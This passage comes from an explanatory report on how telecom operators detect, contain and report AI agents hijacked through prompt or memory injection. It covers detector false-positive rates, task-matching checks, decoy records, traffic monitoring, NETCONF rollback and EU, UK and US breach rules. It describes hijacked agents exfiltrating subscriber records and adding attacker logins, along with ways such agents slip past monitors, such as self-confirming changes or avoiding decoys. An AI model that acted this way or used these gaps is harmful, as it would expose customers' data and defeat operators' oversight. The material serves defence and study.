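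New tools can also cause false alarms. When the researchers hid all the tool names from one detector, its false-positive rate rose from 4.5 to 73.7 per cent. Telecom agents can gain tools while they are running, so the operator should recheck its alert thresholds whenever it adds one. Training the detector with some tool names missing largely solved the problem in these tests.

Sharma's telecom design includes a simple baseline for network changes. It checks for an agent that changes the same setting too often, changes that keep reversing each other, and many agents changing the same target at once. But the design rates every read as low risk, so a compromised agent could open customer records all day and the system would log each lookup without flagging it.

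### Matching actions to the assigned task

A more direct method is to check whether each action serves the current task. AlignmentCheck, a tool from Meta, uses a language model to compare what the user asked for with what the agent has done, and to judge whether the latest step serves some other purpose. The model isn't shown any tool results, so hidden instructions in those results can't influence the check directly.

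Abbasi and colleagues found that this method carried over to AgentDojo much better than the trained detectors, with an AUROC of 0.93, but it still produced many false alarms. With Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 90 per cent of hijacked sessions but also 17.3 per cent of harmless ones. If 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked, 9.6 per cent of its alerts would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged only 3.8 per cent of harmless sessions, which would make 32 per cent of alerts real at the same attack rate. On the synthetic records, however, the Claude version flagged 31.3 per cent of harmless sessions.

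Ordinary software can do part of this job more reliably by comparing the customer in each database lookup with the customer named on the agent's ticket. In the earlier example of one hidden lookup for every 50 tickets, this check would expose every lookup that had no matching ticket. It would miss an agent that opened a customer's record for a legitimate ticket and then passed the contents to an attacker. An attacker who filed a ticket in the victim's name would also get past it.

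Some legitimate lookups won't match either. A customer may call about a parent's phone, or the agent may check neighbours' accounts during an outage. The operator can reduce these false alarms by recording linked accounts and allowing lookups in the affected area during an outage, but an attacker could use these exceptions too.

The software can compare each network change with the approval records. In the simulation by Shayoni and colleagues, a check of this kind before each change stopped every unsafe action. An operator that can't install the check in front of older equipment could run the same comparison every few minutes, which would find unapproved changes soon after they happen.

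### Comparing the report with the network

Suppose an agent writes in a ticket that it restored the settings of one router port. A separate program, using its own account, reads the router's configuration and compares it with a copy from before the task. The program finds that the port's settings are back to normal, but that the router now also accepts remote logins from a new address, which the agent added to let the attacker in.

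The prototype by Yu and colleagues similarly compares a radio unit's current settings with an approved baseline. It can reveal problems such as disabled encryption or overly broad permissions. It doesn't block anything, so the operator still has to respond.

This comparison is probably the best way to find hidden network changes. It produces few false alarms if the operator keeps accurate change records, but it also flags changes that engineers fail to document. It can't detect an agent that only reads data. It also wouldn't catch an insecure repair that the agent reports accurately, unless another rule forbids the insecure setting.

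### Decoy subscriber records

An operator can add invented customers to its database as decoys. No real customer will call about these records, so an agent that opens one is either compromised or has made a mistake. The case for decoys in this setting rests on reasoning about how attackers would search.

The value of decoy records depends mostly on how many records the attacker opens. Suppose a database of 10 million customers contains 1,000 decoys. An agent that copied a million random records would open about 100 decoys. An agent that made 100 hidden lookups a day would have only a 26 per cent chance of opening one in a month. If the attacker wanted a particular politician's location, the agent would not need to open any decoys.

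Decoys have to look real, but they will cause false alarms if they appear in billing runs, marketing lists or surname searches. The operator should also keep the list of decoys away from its agents, because an agent that can read the list could avoid the decoys.

### Watching outbound traffic

Stolen data has to leave the operator's systems, and an attacker with lasting control needs a way to send new instructions. Firewalls can record where each agent connects, how often, and how much it sends. In the OpenClaw demonstration, the hijacked assistant contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes, a pattern that would stand out on a machine with only a few approved connections.

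Small leaks through an approved service are much harder to find. If an agent handles 5,000 tickets a day and sends its model provider 100 kilobytes for each, it sends 500 megabytes a day. A hundred stolen records of one kilobyte each would increase that traffic by only 0.02 per cent. Li points out that these requests are normally encrypted, so the operator needs to inspect or restrict them before they leave. The operator should also check which account each request uses, because an attacker could send data to an approved provider through their own account.

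The attacker may not need an unusual connection. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that when someone manipulates a chatbot into revealing another customer's data, the request looks like any other successful request in the network traffic. If a telecom agent answers customers directly, the operator has to check whether each reply contains data about anyone other than the customer receiving it.

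### Stopping the agent

With so many false alarms, an operator can't shut down an agent after every alert. An attacker could exploit such a rule by provoking alerts until the operator switched off its own agents. It makes more sense to pause a single ticket after a weak warning and stop the whole agent after strong evidence, such as an unapproved configuration change. The winning team at a TM Forum hackathon in October 2026 demonstrated a version of this in a simulated telecom network. When autonomous operations exceeded preset limits, the team's system stopped them and asked a person for approval, according to TelecomTV.

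Once the operator has strong evidence, the order of the next steps matters:

1. **Revoke the agent's credentials** at the databases, routers and other services that accept them. This works even if the attacker controls the agent's machine. Some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether it is still valid, so the operator may also have to block the account and close open sessions.
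2. **Isolate the agent** from the network and from other agents, and prevent automatic restarts.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the logs, memory, configuration, tool versions and recent inputs before changing them. AI Investigations (2026), an online playbook with no named author, suggests suspending the agent's process instead of ending it, which keeps its short-term memory available.
4. **Reverse its changes**, starting with any that affect emergency calls or give the attacker another way in.
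5. **Inspect connected agents**, especially those that received its messages, shared its memory or used the same tools.
6. **Rebuild the agent** from clean memory and configuration, with new credentials.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice on credentials and suggests disabling an agent's tools or switching to read-only ones. Read-only tools would stop a repurposed agent from changing routers, but would let a covert one keep collecting customer data. If the operator doesn't yet know what the attacker wants, disabling the tools is safer.

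Sharma notes that the management framework in 3GPP's network standards lets an operator switch an entire AI function on or off, but not block a single unsafe decision. If one function handles a whole region, the operator would have to stop all its work there to contain one bad run.

*TrajAD* (2026) checks an agent's steps for ordinary mistakes as it works. When it finds one, it stops the agent before the next step and lets it resume from the faulty one. This wouldn't be enough after an attack, because the agent's memory might still contain the attacker's text, and going back a step doesn't retrieve a sent email or restart a router.

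### Automatic rollback in network equipment

Network equipment already has a useful safeguard against bad changes. Many routers accept configuration through NETCONF, a standard protocol from the Internet Engineering Task Force. One of its optional features, the confirmed commit, makes a change temporary until somebody confirms it:

1. The agent sends a new configuration and marks the change as needing confirmation.
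2. The router applies the change and starts a timer.
3. A separate system checks that the router still works and that the change matches an approved request.
4. If the check passes, that system sends a confirmation and the change becomes permanent. Otherwise the router restores the previous configuration when the timer runs out.

The standard requires the device to reverse a change that isn't confirmed within the time limit, which is 600 seconds by default, according to the text reproduced in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* recommends the feature for changes that might cut off management access. The router can then recover without anyone travelling to the site.

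Shutting down the agent can trigger the rollback sooner, because the router restores the old configuration immediately if the session that made the change ends before the time limit. But a change made with the "persist" option survives the end of the session. The operator must then either wait for the timer or send a command to cancel the change, as Kent (2019) explained on the standard's mailing list in *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*.

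This defence works only if the agent cannot confirm its own changes. NETCONF's confirmation feature was designed mainly to catch mistakes, and a compromised agent with an ordinary account could send the confirmation itself. An operator could prevent this by putting a gateway in front of the routers to add the confirmation requirement to every change and reject confirmations from agents.

A confirmed commit also can't undo a change after someone has confirmed it. If an investigation finds a harmful change from three weeks ago, the operator needs a saved configuration from before then. Restoring the whole file would also remove every legitimate change made since, so engineers may have to reverse the harmful lines by hand. A rollback can't recover customer data that has already left the network.

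### Why a restart may not be enough

A false note in an agent's long-term memory survives a restart. Suppose hidden text in a ticket made the agent save the note "send a copy of each outage report to this address". The restarted agent would find the note the next time it handled an outage and could resume sending reports to the attacker. Replacing the agent's credentials wouldn't stop this, because it would send the reports with the new ones.

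*AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has separate sample procedures for prompt injection, memory injection and poisoned reference documents. For memory injection, Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, recommends finding out when the false memory was added, restoring a copy from before that date, and rechecking every decision the agent made after that date.

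Finding the date the attack began may be difficult. If a malicious note arrived on 3 March and the operator noticed the attack on 20 April, restoring a copy from 1 March would lose about seven weeks of useful notes. Engineers could review those notes and add the good ones back. This is much easier if each note includes the number of the ticket it came from, because engineers can then search for other notes from the same source. If nobody can tell when the attack began, starting with an empty memory is safer.

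The operator must also remove whatever compromised the agent. A clean agent that reads the same malicious ticket may save the same false note. Restoring an old copy won't help if it contains the same poisoned tool or backdoored model.

Other agents can also reintroduce the attack. If the compromised agent saved notes to a shared memory or sent them to a planner, the rebuilt agent could receive them again. The operator should clean the connected agents before reconnecting any of them. Each agent's log may look normal on its own, so Li recommends linking related actions across agents.

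### Working without the agent

While the agent is offline, people have to do its work. If it normally handles 5,000 tickets a day and an engineer needs 15 minutes for each, that is 1,250 hours, or about 156 eight-hour shifts, a day. Few operators that bought agents to save labour will have that many spare engineers. If 10 per cent of tickets are urgent, handling only those would take about 16 shifts a day, which is much more realistic.

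The operator needs to decide in advance which tickets can wait. Engineers need working accounts, current procedures and regular practice, because they may have handled few routine faults since the agent took over. Older scripts could do some simple jobs if they don't depend on the agent's credentials or data.

Terje Jensen, a security officer at the Norwegian operator Telenor, told TelecomTV that the company is reviewing whether its contingency and recovery plans can handle new situations that advanced AI models might cause. He didn't describe a plan for the loss of Telenor's own agents.

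The rebuilt agent can return to service gradually. It could first propose repairs for engineers to carry out, then handle simple tickets with narrow permissions. Replaying the tickets it processed during the attack would be a useful test, provided its tools are connected to a copy of the network.

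## What do telecom standards and laws require?

An operator that discovers a compromised agent may have to warn the authorities within 24 hours. The duty comes from general laws on security and data breaches, which apply whether an intruder used an AI agent or a stolen password. Telecom standards deal mostly with how components prove their identity, which doesn't help much when an attacker controls an agent with a valid identity.

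Only the laws bind every operator they cover. Operators must follow a finished standard only if a law, licence or contract requires it, and draft studies are not binding. The advice from OWASP, Ericsson and NGMN on limiting agents' access is also voluntary.

### What a valid token proves

3GPP's security specification for 5G, TS 33.501, is a finished standard. When one core function calls another, the check works roughly like this:

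1. The two functions exchange certificates, and each proves that it holds the matching private key.
2. The caller presents a token that names the caller, the functions and services it may use, and an expiry time.
3. The receiving function checks the token and answers the request.

A compromised agent would pass this check because its key and token are genuine. They identify the agent and what it may use, but not the ticket it is working on or whose instructions led to the request. An operator could add that information with task credentials, but the standard doesn't require them.

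The O-RAN Alliance's security specifications for xApps and rApps cover signed software packages, authentication and authorisation, which help keep unapproved applications out. A signature check would not detect an approved application acting on an attacker's false data, because the application's signature is still valid.

ETSI's baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223, addresses the problem more directly. The standard, which ETSI announced in January 2026, covers AI systems in general. It requires that an AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that its function needs, and that operators should log its actions and look for unexpected behaviour. But an agent's function is usually broader than its current task, so an operator could follow the permissions rule and still have a customer-service agent that can open every subscriber's record.

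ETSI's 2025 reports on agent-based core networks are studies, so they impose no duties on operators. They also favour opacity between agents, which would help a compromised agent go unnoticed.

### 3GPP's study of 6G security

3GPP's security group, SA3, is studying what 6G will need. In autumn 2025, some members proposed adding AI security as a separate area of the study. One objection was that "AI agent" had no definition. According to 3GPP's record, the reply was that the term would follow the architecture group's usage, which was still provisional.

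The idea had much wider support by February 2026, when SA3 met in Goa. Members combined several proposals into one, 3GPP's *SA#NEW- AI Security* (2026), backed by 14 organisations. These included Nokia, Ericsson, Huawei and ZTE, although European and Chinese suppliers disagree about where agents should sit in the 6G core. The very short text would have covered the security and privacy of whatever AI mechanisms two other 3GPP studies defined, but it named no threats or requirements.

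The group didn't approve the proposal. 3GPP's *Tdoc List* (2026), which records the meeting's decisions, marks it as "noted" and gives no reason. The group did approve a new area on data collection for security monitoring, proposed by Ericsson, Nokia, AT&T, T-Mobile US and the American NSA, among others.

Version 0.3.0 of 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (TR 33.801-01, 2026) followed that meeting. It adds a description of the core-network security area, which previously had none, and a seventh area, monitoring. It also adds the first four key issues, which are the problems the group has agreed to study: trust between parts of the network, the hierarchy of encryption keys, low-level radio control messages, and security when phones move between base stations. None of them is about AI, and the draft has no solutions or conclusions yet.

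The monitoring area could still help detect compromised agents. It covers security data from the core, the systems that operate and maintain the network, and phones' communication with the network. An investigator could use this data to find an agent that made unusual requests to the core. However, 3GPP leaves the analysis software outside its scope and hasn't yet decided whether to include data from the radio network.

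The group also disagrees about whether the study should include an annex describing possible attackers. At the February meeting, ten organisations wanted to remove it and nine wanted to keep it. The next version defines an attacker by location and access, but doesn't yet describe any specific attackers. The description would matter for agents because someone who controls an agent is already inside the network and has valid credentials.

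3GPP's AI security work for 5G also concentrates on access. 3GPP's *Presentation of Report to TSG* (2026) summarises a study of the data that phones send for training AI models. The study's key issues include user consent, authentication, authorisation and protecting the data in transit. 3GPP's *Presentation of TR 33.786 to SA plenary* (2026) describes a second study, on authentication and authorisation for 3GPP's AI support services.

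A draft 5G specification on security events, TS 33.502, may be more useful against a hijacked agent. In February the group approved additions from eight operators, including Vodafone, Verizon and China Mobile, on detecting changed settings and unexpected patterns of communication between core functions. A hijacked agent might trigger a security event if it contacted functions it normally has no reason to use, but probably not if it made a normal request about the wrong customer.

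Work on 6G was still at an early stage after the Goa meeting. Ericsson's *Designing 6G security*, a company blog post from April 2026, says SA3 "will define" standards for securing AI systems. In July, Shuang and Menghan reported that 3GPP's draft service requirements for 6G contained six functional requirements for AI, which members were still discussing. The 6G security study has no formal approval and, according to its cover page, must not be implemented.

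### EU law

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, applies to telecom operators through national laws. Article 21 requires them to manage security risks with measures that include access control, incident handling and supply-chain security. The article doesn't mention AI agents, but an agent with access to customer records is part of the systems an operator must protect.

Article 23 requires operators to report significant incidents in stages:

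- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware
- a final report within a month of that notification, or a progress report if the incident is still going on.

An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the operator, or considerable damage to other people. The Commission regulation that sets detailed thresholds covers cloud companies and some other digital businesses, but not telecom operators. Whether a leak of 3,000 customer records counts as significant may therefore depend on national rules and on what the records contain.

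Operators have a separate duty to report breaches of personal data, whether or not the incident is significant. Under Commission Regulation 611/2013, they must notify the national authority within 24 hours of detecting the breach, where feasible. They must also tell subscribers without undue delay if the breach is likely to harm their privacy. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this telecom duty, which would leave operators under the EU's general data-protection rules.

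The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems probably do not cover every telecom agent. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public telecom networks. High-risk systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, which covers both covert malicious activity and repurposing. An agent that answers billing questions is unlikely to be a safety component, while one that protects a site's equipment from dangerous overheating is more likely to qualify.

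These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). For systems used in critical infrastructure, the new date is 2 December 2027. The delay doesn't affect NIS2 or the rules on data breaches.

### UK law

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which amended the Communications Act 2003, requires providers to identify, reduce and prepare for the risk of security compromises. Its definition of a security compromise includes unauthorised access to a network and anything connected with the network that compromises the confidentiality of stored data. It would therefore cover the theft of customer records by an attacker using an authorised agent.

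The duty to report to Ofcom, the telecom regulator, is narrower. A provider must report a compromise as soon as reasonably practicable if it significantly affects the operation of the network or service. It must also report unauthorised access that would let somebody cause such an effect later. A hijacked agent that can only read customer records might meet neither condition, but one that can also reconfigure routers could meet the second.

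The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 add more specific duties, including monitoring and access control. Providers must keep records of access to security-critical functions for at least 13 months. But the regulations define these functions by their importance to running the network, so a customer database might not qualify. A government code of practice gives more detailed guidance. Ignoring the code isn't an offence in itself, but Ofcom can take it into account.

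As in the EU, telecom companies must report personal data breaches separately. They must notify the Information Commissioner within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible. The limit was 24 hours until Parliament changed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

### US rules

Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules require carriers to take reasonable measures to discover and prevent unauthorised access to information about customers' use of the network, such as whom they call. A carrier must notify the FBI and the Secret Service within seven business days after it reasonably determines that a breach has happened.

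The FCC adopted broader breach-reporting rules in 2023. They add the FCC to the list of agencies to notify, cover more kinds of personal information and include accidental breaches. If customers might suffer harm, the carrier must also tell them within 30 days. Under both the old and new rules, carriers have seven business days to tell law enforcement. A federal appeals court upheld the 2023 rules in August 2025, but the new reporting provisions also needed approval from the White House budget office before they could take effect.

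The difference matters most when an operator can't tell an attack from a mistake. The older rule covers only intentional access, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that accidentally opened the wrong records. It also protects call and usage information but not a simple list of names and addresses.

American carriers also briefly had a broader security duty. In January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon intrusions, the FCC ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew that ruling in November 2025.

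### An agent that exports customer data for a month

Suppose an operator serves customers in the EU, the UK and the US. On 2 March 2027 an attacker takes control of its customer-service agent, which keeps closing tickets normally. Each day the agent also opens 100 customer records unrelated to those tickets and sends their contents, including details of whom the customers called, to the attacker. By the end of 31 March it has exported 3,000 records, some from each region.

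In an invented case, a check on Thursday 1 April finds lookups that match no ticket, and the operator pauses the agent. At 09:00 on Tuesday 6 April, investigators confirm that customer data left the network. These deadlines come from applying the rules to this example, because no regulator is known to have dealt with a real case like it.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline, counting from 6 April |
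|---|---|---|
| EU telecom breach rule | Enough awareness of a data breach to report it meaningfully | 7 April, 09:00 |
| NIS2, if the incident is significant | Becoming aware of the significant incident | Early warning: 7 April, 09:00. Notification: 9 April, 09:00 |
| UK data-breach rule | Becoming aware of the breach | 9 April, 09:00 |
| Report to Ofcom, if the incident qualifies | The provider's duty to report arises | As soon as reasonably practicable |
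| FCC rules, both versions | Reasonably determining that a breach happened | 15 April |

None of these reporting deadlines is counted from 2 March, when the agent exported the first record, and an operator that never discovers the theft never faces one. But the operator's duty to protect customers' data applied throughout March, so a regulator could penalise it for poor access controls or monitoring even if it reported the breach on time.

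The operator might argue that it became aware of the breach on 6 April, while a regulator might choose 1 April. If the date was 1 April, the first EU deadline would have passed on 2 April, before investigators knew whether the alert was real. The FCC's 2023 order gives a clearer test. Under that order, a carrier has determined that a breach happened once its information makes a breach more likely than not. Most alerts about hijacked agents may be false, so a single alert might not meet that test. But an operator can't safely wait until it understands the whole attack, and the EU rules let it send an incomplete first report.

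The operator would probably still have to report the breach even if the agent used valid credentials, because the operator never authorised the attacker to receive the data of customers the agent was meant to help. The valid credentials would make the breach harder to prove, though, because investigators would have to match lookups to tickets. None of these rules specifically requires an operator to keep records that link every action to a task.

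Standards and laws also don't settle how narrow an agent's access must be. Rules that call for "appropriate" or "reasonable" measures could support a case for limiting an agent's access to the customer on its current ticket, but they don't require it. A regulator might accept broader access if the operator monitored it well, and would probably consider what other operators do.

If a supplier ran the agent, the operator would still have a duty to report, though its contract might let it recover some of the costs. The contract would also need to require the supplier to warn the operator quickly, because otherwise the two companies could spend days disputing whether an alert was real. None of the rules sets a test that the agent must pass before it can return to service.
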